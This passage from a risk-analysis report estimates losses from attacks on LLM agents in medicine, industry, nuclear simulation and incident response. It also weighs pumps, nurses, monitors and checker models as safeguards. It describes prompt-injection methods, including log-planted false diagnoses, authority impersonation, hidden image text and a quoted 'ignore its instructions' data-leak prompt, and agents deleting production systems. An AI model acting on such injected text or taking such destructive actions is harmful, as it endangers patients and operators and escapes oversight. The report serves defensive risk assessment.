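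These results provide little evidence that developers train their models hardest against the worst outcomes, which would make S fall as C rises. The clearest exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three times to recommend thalidomide.

In a smaller experiment with a refined attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. Five runs show that the failure is possible but give only a rough estimate of its rate. A model that fails 55% of the time would fail all five runs in about one experiment out of 20.

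The study did not measure P₂, because the patients were simulated and no clinician took part. The harm would also depend on whether a patient could get the substance. Anyone can buy ginseng in a shop, but thalidomide needs a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would normally have to make the same mistake. The attacker needs some way to alter what the patient sends, such as a malicious browser extension. The study did not address how many attackers have such access, which affects A.

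Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attacks on four models that interpret images. They used scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, and all the images looked highly suspicious. The researchers tried to make the models report a healthy organ by putting an instruction to do so in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it.

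| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the increase in missed cancers, which suits a risk calculation because it excludes errors the model would have made anyway. Even without an attack, GPT-4o missed more than one cancer in five. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, an instruction in faint or tiny letters, which a person could easily overlook, did about as much damage as one in large, clear text.

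A missed cancer can be fatal, so the worst outcome is catastrophic on the scale the FDA quotes. But the harm develops more slowly than harm from an overdose, and a second reader or a later scan may catch the mistake. Clusmann and colleagues did not test how often these checks would catch it. Because they chose obvious cancers, a doctor who looked at the same image would probably see the tumour. The danger would be greater if a hospital used the model to decide which images a doctor looks at.

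A successful attack can also expose information without injuring anyone. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of LLM security in health systems, gives the example of a message that tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. The five-level scale does not cover this harm because it describes only discomfort, injury and death, but the leak could affect thousands of patients at once and nobody could reverse it.

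A hospital can't use either experiment to set p for the dosing agent. The agent's rate of 0.5% per attempt is far below the rates reported for the models tested. Those models are old, the attacks differ, and the output is advice or a description, whereas the dosing agent has to produce a command that a pump will accept. Setting p to 94% would give practically the same $1 million a year as assuming the worst case.

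### Industrial systems

*Operational technology* is computing that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the machinery at a dam or a wastewater plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where companies typically use AI in such plants. Predictive models work close to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault. LLMs are mostly in the business network, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. Most LLMs in industry therefore have little direct authority over equipment.

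CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. False information could create unsafe operating conditions, damage equipment and halt production. Frequent minor errors can matter too, because false alarms cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

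An attack on an LLM that only handles documents corrupts paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested prompt injection in industrial documents across tasks such as procurement, customs classification, quality inspection and predictive maintenance. Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Success depended more on the attacker's goal than on the task. In predictive maintenance, attempts to falsify content succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 27% for attempts to suppress content.

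Those goals could lead to different losses. CISA gives a fictional example of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and lists the risk that the owner replaces equipment too early. A false warning would have that effect. Hiding a real warning could let the generator fail in service, which would usually cost more. As with CAISI's hijacking tasks, the overall rate of 65.1% is not the right figure for either goal. In either case, someone would have to act on the document before any loss occurred, and the experiment ended before that step.

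*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM agents far more authority, though only in a simulation. Five agents ran the control room of a nuclear power plant. One had final command, two operated the reactor and turbine sides, one did minor field work and one advised on safety. The attacker sent messages while posing as someone such as a regulator, a manager or an equipment supplier. It had up to ten turns, and after each one it learned a little about how the team had reacted.

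The simulator tracked six *critical safety functions*, conditions that a plant must maintain to stay safe, and rated each as intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeded only if at least one function was lost. This criterion uses the simulated plant's state, so it avoids the errors of a judge that reads text. Each session covers a series of attempts, so the result estimates S for a ten-turn campaign.

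Lee, Choi and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, an attacking model wrote new messages for each team in 574 sessions per model. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. In the second, they replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models.

| Model running all five roles | New attacks | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
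| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the four models against replayed attacks, but did worse than the other model that faced new ones. The replayed messages could not adapt to the team's reactions, and the researchers had written some of them against a different model, so the new attacks are closer to what a determined attacker could do. Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four, so a plant owner could not assume that an attack that failed against one model would fail against its replacement.

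Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy. In the new attacks, it succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attempts to extract the agents' hidden instructions succeeded only 9.0% and 10.6% of the time, respectively.

These rates measure how often an attack creates what ISO calls a hazardous situation. They are not probabilities of a nuclear accident, because the experiment leaves P₂, the probability that such a situation leads to harm, unknown. The simulator is an abstract text model with no realistic reactor physics, fixed rules stand in for the human who approves high-impact actions, and each run stops when a safety function is lost. The rates also exclude attacks that only degrade a safety function, although that could force a costly shutdown in a real plant. All four models are small, so larger ones might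 do better.

By contrast, *SiLR* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 60 attempts, across three scenarios, on LLM agents that control simulated energy systems. A separate program checked every proposed action against physical safety limits before letting it through. The attacks included false readings of the system's state and injected instructions to push equipment to an aggressive setting. The 95% interval for the success rate still extends to 6%, not far below the lowest rate in the replayed nuclear sessions.

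The zero in *SiLR* is the result for the model and the safety check together, so it estimates S × F. The check rejected many more actions during prompt injection, which suggests that the attacks did influence the model.

### Incident response

An incident-response agent relies on *telemetry*, the logs and measurements that a computer system records about itself. Outsiders can influence this record, because a website often logs text from the requests that strangers send to it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, used such text to make agents weaken the systems they were supposed to repair. ("AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations.)

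The attacker sends a website faulty requests that contain a false diagnosis and a suggested repair. The site writes this text into its error log. In the experiments, more than 100 errors within a minute triggered an alert and started the agent, which then read the log and often adopted the suggestion. In one example, the attacker blamed the errors on the web server's version and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent looked up the server's actual version number and included it in its report, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

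Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site), two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The attack succeeded in about 90% of all trials and in 82% of those on the hotel site, where the attacker could plant text only in web addresses. It succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o. The researchers also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, which tell the model outright to do something else, on the combination they considered easiest to attack, and all ten failed.

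The three repairs differ in the damage they could do.

| Harmful repair | Success rate | What it would give the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Install software from a malicious source | 88% | The ability to run any code on the system |
| Return to an older version of a program | 93% | A publicly known security hole to exploit |
| Weaken the security settings | 88% | Easier eavesdropping, for example |

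The most damaging goal was about as easy to achieve as the mildest, as in the medical-advice study. The loss from each repair would depend on the data and services the affected server can access.

Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. In a real company, an engineer might reject a proposed repair, and the attacker might still have to exploit the weakness after the repair was made. The trials ran on test systems, so they don't measure how often those later steps would succeed or how much harm would follow. But the attack requires no account or inside knowledge, only a public website whose telemetry the agent reads. This could make A much higher than it is for an agent that reads only a hospital's internal records, and an attacker who fails can easily try again.

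The two real incidents provide the evidence of consequences that these trials lack, but neither involved an attacker. One is the PocketOS deletion, and the other is an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding tool caused a 13-hour outage when it deleted and recreated a system that customers used. Amazon rejects this explanation and blames a misconfigured access role, an error it says could have occurred with any developer tool. Amazon also says that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

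Both incidents involved access that was broader than intended, whoever is right about the cause. PocketOS lost the database its customers needed to do business, while Amazon lost the use of a reporting tool in one region. Two incidents are far too few to give an average for C, and they provide no evidence about S because nobody attacked either system. But they do help estimate how much damage a successful attack could do, because an attacker who gained control of the PocketOS agent could have deleted the same database with the same token.

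### When a text-only assistant does serious harm

The shop assistant's loss of $5 per reply depends on who reads the reply. In the running example, the person who sees the insult spent several minutes trying to get it. The loss could be much larger if one person planted the instruction and another read the result. For example, a false product review could make the assistant tell customers that a cleaning product is safe to drink.

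The patient conversations in the medical-advice study were also text-only. The models could not prescribe or administer anything, but some of their recommendations could have killed or permanently injured someone who followed them. Lee, Jun and colleagues point out that patients, unlike health professionals, may lack the expertise to recognise invented evidence. A text-only assistant with almost no authority of its own can still cause serious harm if a reader trusts its advice and acts on it.

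P₂ therefore varies greatly between readers. A reply that encourages self-harm might disgust most customers, but it could contribute to the death of someone in a crisis. The retailer cannot tell from a single message which kind of reader it has, so its average loss has to include the harm to the rare reader for whom the reply is dangerous.

Even a very small chance of serious harm can change the ranking. Suppose an offensive reply occasionally leads to a loss of $5 million, the same as the average wrong dose. The shop assistant produces 6,000 offensive replies a year, and its expected loss is about $19,000 below the dosing agent's. The two systems tie if the chance of serious harm per reply is

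19,000 / (6,000 × 5,000,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

This is about one reply in 1.6 million. At that rate, the retailer would see such a harm about once in 260 years, so it could not tell from its own records whether the true rate was higher or lower. The comparison between the two systems therefore depends on two rare events, a successful attack on the dosing agent and a serious injury from the shop assistant's words.

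Such harms become visible when a system has many users. If a supplier ran the same assistant for 1,000 similar retailers, the assistant would produce six million offensive replies a year and, at the same rate, cause about four serious harms. For a fair comparison, the dosing agent also has to be scaled up to 1,000 similar hospitals, where about ten wrong doses a year would reach patients.

The two systems would still differ in how many people a single attack can reach. A false statement on one manufacturer's product page could mislead every retailer's assistant that draws on the page, and all their customers could receive the same dangerous advice on the same day. An attacker who plants an instruction in one patient's record can change only that patient's dose.

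## How much credit do downstream controls deserve?

The dosing agent's F of 0.01 assumes that the pump's limit and the nurse's check each fail 10% of the time, and that one failure does not make the other more likely. The shop assistant would rank first if F were below about 0.006, and the dosing agent's lead would widen if F were above 0.01. Chemical engineers have put numbers on safeguards like these for decades, and they have rules about which ones count and how much.

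### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method behind the fuel-tank studies, takes one accident scenario at a time. An analyst estimates how often the cause of the accident, called the *initiating event*, occurs. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each safeguard's *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the safeguard does not work on an occasion that calls for it:

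frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose a tank's level gauge fails once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless something stops it. An operator who hears a separate alarm fails to act one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The company compares that figure with the highest frequency it will tolerate.

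For the dosing agent, the initiating event is an unauthorised dose change, which happens 0.98 times a year (A × S). Multiplying by 0.1 for the pump's limit and 0.1 for the nurse's check gives the same 0.0098 wrong doses a year as before. The arithmetic is unchanged, but in LOPA a safeguard counts only if it meets certain conditions. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a guide to plant software, lists four such conditions and attributes them to IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems.

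| Condition | Meaning | What it requires of the pump's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The safeguard stops this particular event | The limit covers the drug whose rate the agent changed |
| Independent | It works whatever caused the event and whichever other safeguards have failed | The agent cannot change the limit |
| Dependable | It works as often as the calculation assumes | The pump rejects at least nine in ten unauthorised rates |
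| Auditable | Someone can inspect and test it, and keeps records | Engineers test the limit on a schedule |

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of an alarm that warns of a low liquid level when the usual controller has failed. The alarm qualifies as an independent protection layer (IPL) because it has its own connections and hardware, measures the level that matters, allows routine inspection and is available at least 90% of the time.

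The process-safety company Primatech points out that the same safeguard may deserve credit in one hazard scenario and not in another. For example, a limit that rejects high infusion rates deserves no credit in a scenario where the patient gets too little of a drug.

Builders of AI agents often neglect this condition. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that agent projects tend to rely on general approval, authentication or configuration even when a particular action needs its own control. Among projects whose agents handled credentials in a risky way, 35.6% had no direct practice for managing or hiding secrets. Among projects where the risk came from running commands, 30.5% had no sandbox, an isolated space that restricts what a program can access.

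### Typical failure rates

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 0.01, but no lower.

Automatic protection can do better than people. A *safety instrumented function* combines a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a logic unit that determines the response, and a device, such as a valve, that carries it out. IEC 61508 (the general standard for such systems) and IEC 61511 grade these functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below.

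| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Operator action, typical | 0.1 |
| Operator action, best | 0.01 |
| Ordinary process control system | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| SIL 1 function | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 function | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 function | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 function | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The SIL bands apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For functions that have to act more often, the standards use a failure rate per hour. The figures for the control system and the relief valve come from a table in a LOPA textbook by AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers. For relief valves, the same table lists published values from one failure in ten to one in 100,000, so a typical value is a poor substitute for a plant's own records.

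Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains that IEC 61511 caps the credit for an ordinary control system at a tenfold reduction in risk, however well its owner thinks it works, and allows at most two such credits in one scenario. A standby copy of the control computer does not count as redundancy. By the same reasoning, an untested software filter around an LLM should probably get no more credit than an ordinary control system, and a second copy of the same model probably shouldn't count as redundancy either.

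HSE's 0.1 for operators also depends on how the alarm and the response to it are designed. Under the guidance, a safety alarm should stand out from all others and stay visible, and the written response should be simple, obvious and always the same. The operator needs training in that response, and the plant has to verify that the workload is manageable. The nurse in the running example gets no alarm and has to notice that an ordinary-looking rate is wrong, so the 10% in the worked example may be optimistic.

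The figure also has to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working, including people. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes checks that several companies made on their relief valves. The valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but staff had left a shut-off valve on the same pipe closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. An industry committee concluded that plants with such pipework should assume 10% until independent audits show a lower error rate.

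Bridges and Dowell report the same mistake with automatic functions. A calculation that covers only the instruments can give SIL 3, while the installed system performs at SIL 1 because people sometimes leave it in bypass. If the pump limit's electronics fail once in 1,000 times but staff leave the limit disabled 3% of the time after maintenance, its PFD is about 3.1%.

### When two controls fail together

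Two controls that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent. But controls often share something, such as a power supply or a maintenance team, and a *common-cause failure* disables both at once. In the dosing case, the pump's limit and the nurse's check could both depend on the patient's recorded weight. If that weight is wrong, the limit may be too high and the rate may look reasonable to the nurse.

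The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for this. Let q be each control's probability of failure, and β the share of failures that come from a common cause. The common cause then occurs with probability βq and disables both controls. At all other times, the controls fail independently, each with probability x. For each control to fail 10% of the time overall, with β at 10%, x has to satisfy

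βq + (1 − βq)x = q

0.01 + 0.99x = 0.1, so x = 0.0909

The probability that both fail is

F = βq + (1 − βq)x² = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909² = 0.0182

The pump and the nurse both miss 1.8% of wrong rates, nearly double the 1% expected if they failed independently. The nurse misses 10% of all wrong rates but 18% of those the pump has accepted.

| Common-cause share (β) | Chance that both controls fail | Dosing agent's expected loss per year |
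|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | about $49,000 |
| 10% | 1.8% | about $89,000 |
| 20% | 2.7% | about $130,000 |
| 50% | 5.3% | about $257,000 |
| 100% | 10% | about $489,000 |

A common cause also limits how much adding controls can lower F. With β at 10%, a third control that also fails 10% of the time and shares the same common cause lowers F only from 1.8% to 1.1%. No number of such controls can bring F below 1%, the probability of the common cause. The dosing agent and the shop assistant tie when F is about 0.6%, so adding checks that rely on the same patient record could never move the dosing agent below the shop assistant. Getting a second, separate record of the patient's weight would lower F more.

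According to Bridges and colleagues, an analyst using LOPA may not count any work group, such as one operating shift, more than once in the same scenario. Two nurses on one shift who both check the rate would therefore earn one credit between them. If safeguards are not independent, the analyst has to use a method that models the shared causes explicitly, such as a fault tree.

Bridges and colleagues also doubt that the results are as precise as users believe. The inputs are usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors may not cancel out, because the same management looks after all the equipment and staff. They cite nuclear power, where licensees calculated one core meltdown per million reactor-years. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 1,800. That comparison mixes reactor designs and countries,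 but it shows how badly multiplying small probabilities can underestimate risk when failures share a cause, as at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami led to three meltdowns.

They consider any calculated frequency below one in 10,000 a year meaningless. The dosing agent's wrong doses, at about one a century, are well above that. But if F could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the agent's expected loss ranges from about $4,900 to $489,000, which includes the shop assistant's $30,000. Bridges and colleagues advise trusting comparisons between alternative safeguards more than the numbers themselves. So a hospital can be fairly confident that a separate pump limit is a better safeguard than a second check by the same shift, but much less confident that F is 0.01.

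### Controls around an AI system

The table applies the independence condition to six common controls. Its last column shows which quantity in the risk calculation each control changes, so that nobody credits the same control twice.

| Control | What would make it fail together with the model | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit in equipment | The agent can change the limit, or the limit depends on the same wrong data as the agent's output | F |
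| Narrow permissions | The agent can also reach a credential with wider access | S, or C if the violation remains possible but does less damage |
| Reversible or delayed action | The agent's access extends to the backups or to the delay setting | C, or F if someone cancels the action before harm occurs |
| Output filter | The filter judges the action by the model's own description of it | F |
| Second model as checker | Both models share a base model, or both read the attacker's text | F |
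| Human approval | The approver sees only the evidence that the agent has chosen | F |

Hard limits and narrow permissions are the controls most likely to be independent of the model, because a limit built into a pump works the same way whatever text the model has read. The simulated energy systems in *SiLR*, where no attack succeeded, had this kind of control. However, a limit can still fail if the data it relies on are wrong.

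Permissions often make a violation impossible instead of catching it. If the dosing agent's account can propose an infusion rate but cannot send one to the pump, an attack that tries to make it send one directly has an S of zero. An analyst has to base that estimate on the agent's actual access, which PocketOS would have underestimated. The company would also have been wrong to count its backups as a separate safeguard, because the same deletion removed them.

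A delay only helps if someone uses it. Suppose the hospital holds each new rate for ten minutes before the pump applies it. If nobody checks the rate during that time, the delay only postpones the harm. If a nurse does check it, the delay and the check count as one control, because neither would stop the dose without the other.

Filters and checkers are often language models themselves. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), based on interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, found that many of the developers' controls ran on LLMs, including agents that validate other agents' work and models that act as judges. Such a checker can share the first model's weaknesses. If an attacker's text reaches both models, text that misled the first is more likely to mislead the second. A checker's error rate on ordinary mistakes therefore underestimates its PFD after a successful attack.

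A tester can measure how much two models' failures overlap. Lee, Choi and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models running a simulated nuclear plant, and 50 of the attacks defeated at least one model. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number would have been about 55. The small difference suggests that failures overlapped only slightly more than chance would produce. This is encouraging for using checkers from different model families, but these models were operating the plant rather than checking one another, and the attacker was not trying to mislead two at once.

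Human approval can stop being an independent check without anyone noticing. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) observe in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* that business-process agents often select the evidence people see when deciding whether to approve an action. If the dosing agent writes the summary that justifies a new rate, the nurse is partly using the agent's own account to check its proposal. Showing the clinician's original order next to the proposed rate would give the nurse a separate source.

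### How often people catch a model's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with ordinary reference material. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half of the physicians. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

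The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had good advice. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did, so some may never have seen the errors.

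*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at when physicians change their minds. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first recorded an answer alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their original choice.

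The advice raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. But F covers only cases where the model is wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases (65%) where they thought at least one source supported the model, and in two of the 25 (8%) where they thought none did.

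Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result still matters for attacks, because an attacker who can plant a false instruction can often also plant a justification for it, as with the invented studies in the medical-advice experiment. An approver may then find the wrong output more convincing than an ordinary error.

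Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

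The next table shows how the dosing agent's expected loss would change if the nurse did no better than these physicians. The pump's failure rate stays at 10%, and the two controls are assumed to be otherwise independent.

| Basis for the nurse's miss rate | Miss rate | F | Dosing agent's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 0.01 | about $49,000 |
| Dermatology physicians who began with the right answer | 35% | 0.035 | about $170,000 |
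| AI-trained physicians, estimated for flawed cases | 38% | 0.038 | about $190,000 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 55% | 0.055 | about $270,000 |
| Dermatology physicians who thought a source supported the model | 65% | 0.065 | about $320,000 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 0.080 | about $390,000 |

The studies do not all measure the same thing, and some of the radiologists' errors would have happened without any advice. A nurse comparing a rate with a written order also has an easier task than a physician making a diagnosis. But the nurse would have much less reason to stay alert. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, whereas an attacked rate that the pump has accepted would reach a nurse about once in ten years.

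*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found far less harm in a trial where pathologists reviewed slides with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. The 12 equal 10% of the model's errors, the same as the nurse's assumed miss rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the study's count can leave out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong without the model.

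Better design can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both aids together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the ratings. The researchers also inserted the errors by hand, so the trial does not measure how the three models would rate text an attacker wrote to mislead them.

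### What suppliers can show

A hospital that buys an AI agent has to judge controls that somebody else built. In June 2026, Neelou and colleagues published AI Risk Quadrant scores for 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to agents that manage cloud systems. The Quadrant rates how easily an attacker could compromise each agent, how much damage would follow and how well the agent's defences limit that damage. The defence rating covers input filters, isolation, restrictions on actions, output filters and monitoring.

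Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification. Neelou, who leads the project, told the publication that independent verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential documents from the supplier.

The 83% is therefore not a failure rate, because the survey involved no attacks on the agents and a defence without public evidence may work well. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the method, allows the full three points only for controls that outsiders can verify, for example through published security research or code open to inspection. Technical documentation from the supplier can earn two points, and a control that assessors infer from the design can earn one. The scores are for each product's default settings, so a customer who has switched on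 extra controls may be better protected than the scores suggest. Several of the survey's authors work for Adversa AI, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Because this evidence is missing, a buyer who has only public information cannot treat most claimed controls as auditable, which LOPA requires. The buyer can ask for confidential test results or run tests, but until it has results, it has no basis for entering a low value of F.

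Neelou and colleagues also report that sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and that isolation in a container or in the cloud cuts it by a factor of about six. These factors come from the survey's own scores, not from counts of successful or failed attacks, so an analyst cannot use 1/2.6 or 1/6 as a probability of failure. The analyst can instead treat them as a reason to ask about isolation first.

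### Preventing harm or recording it

According to the survey, 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. The survey also found that 37% do well on logging but badly on the four kinds of defence that prevent or limit harm. Neelou and colleagues describe audit features in such agents as useful for investigating afterwards, not as controls.

A monitor prevents harm only if

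time to detect + time to respond < time until harm

Suppose a monitor flags a wrong infusion rate after two minutes and a nurse needs another five to reach the pump. If the drug does no lasting damage for 20 minutes, they can prevent the injury, and the hospital can count them in F. If the damage begins after three minutes, they can only shorten the exposure. That may lower C, the average loss per event, but not the number of patients harmed. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor that alerted a person could not have been counted in F.

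The times vary from one event to the next, so the PFD of a monitor is the probability that detection and response together take longer than the harm does. A hospital that knows only the average times can badly misjudge the PFD. Suppose the response takes five minutes on most shifts but half an hour on one shift in five. The average is ten minutes, but for a drug that does damage after 20 minutes, the monitor fails 20% of the time if wrong rates are equally likely on every shift.

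The survey found the strongest monitoring in agents that run cloud systems and other infrastructure, a class that includes incident-response agents. But that monitoring mostly covers the infrastructure, not the agent's decisions. If an attacker steers the agent into an action its account permits, the action can look like routine maintenance.

A log that nobody reads in time should have a PFD of 1 in the calculation. It can still be worth keeping because it helps the hospital estimate A and S, find out which patients received a wrong dose, and fix the weakness before the next campaign.

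### Testing a control against attackers

Records of ordinary mistakes can give the wrong PFD for an attack. Suppose 90% of the wrong rates that staff enter by accident are above the pump's limit, so the limit misses 10% of them. An attacker chooses rates deliberately, and if only 40% of the rates in realistic attacks are above the limit, the same limit misses 60%. If the nurse's check still misses 10%, F rises from 0.01 to 0.06 and the dosing agent's expected loss rises to about $293,000.

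The way a control fails also matters. The next table compares three controls that each fail 10% of the time on average, and shows the chance that at least one of ten violations gets past each control.

| Why the control fails 10% of the time | Chance that at least one of ten violations gets through |
|---|---|
| It is out of order 10% of the time and otherwise stops everything | 10% |
| It misses each violation at random with a 10% chance | 65% |
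| It always misses one kind of violation in ten, and the attacker tries all ten kinds | 100% |

Process-industry figures mostly describe the first kind, such as a stuck valve. An LLM-based filter is more likely to resemble the other two. The difference hardly affects the dosing agent, because a campaign rarely produces more than one violation. It could matter a lot for an incident-response agent like those Pasquini and colleagues attacked, with success in about 90% of trials.

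The injection probes that Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 5 cut the stronger automated attacker's success rate per attempt by 80% but made no difference over 200 attempts. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) based on single attempts would therefore have overstated the protection they gave against repeated attempts.

Testers can measure a control without waiting for the model to fail. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, producing 300 unauthorised dose changes would take about 60,000 attacks. The hospital can instead send unauthorised rates straight to a pump in a test environment, as long as they resemble the rates an attacker would choose. By the rule of three, about 30 tests without a miss support a PFD of at most 10%, and 300 support at most 1%. The hospital should test the nurse's check only with rates that the pump accepts, since a nurse wouldn't have to catch the others. Testers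 should also be able to see the results and change their approach, because a real attacker may do the same.

The people who act as downstream controls need testing too. Bridges and colleagues say that most companies they work with inspect their equipment but have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms. A hospital could run unannounced drills with simulated patients. However, nurses who expect a drill may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

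When a supplier provides the results, the buyer has to check what counts as success. Neelou and colleagues recommend asking for attack tests that show a control blocking the action, and treating "detected but not blocked" as a failure. Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* lacked ways to confirm that their controls still worked after release, so a supplier may not have such results. If a control has not been tested, the hospital can set its PFD to 1 and rerun the calculation. Without credit for the nurse, for example, F is 0.1 and the dosing agent's expected loss is about $489,000 a year. Comparing this with the loss when the nurse is credited shows how much the agent's ranking depends on a check that nobody has measured.

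## How do published scoring methods treat a rare failure?

Most organisations rely on published methods that turn a vulnerability into a number, a band or a decision, rather than calculating an expected loss for every flaw. Several groups have adapted such methods to AI. The methods differ in how much weight they give to the success rate, the consequences and the downstream controls.

### Where the success rate enters

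FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) covers the most widely used method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. The questions cover the impact of an attack, where it can be launched from, how difficult it is, and what privileges and user help it needs, but not how often it works.

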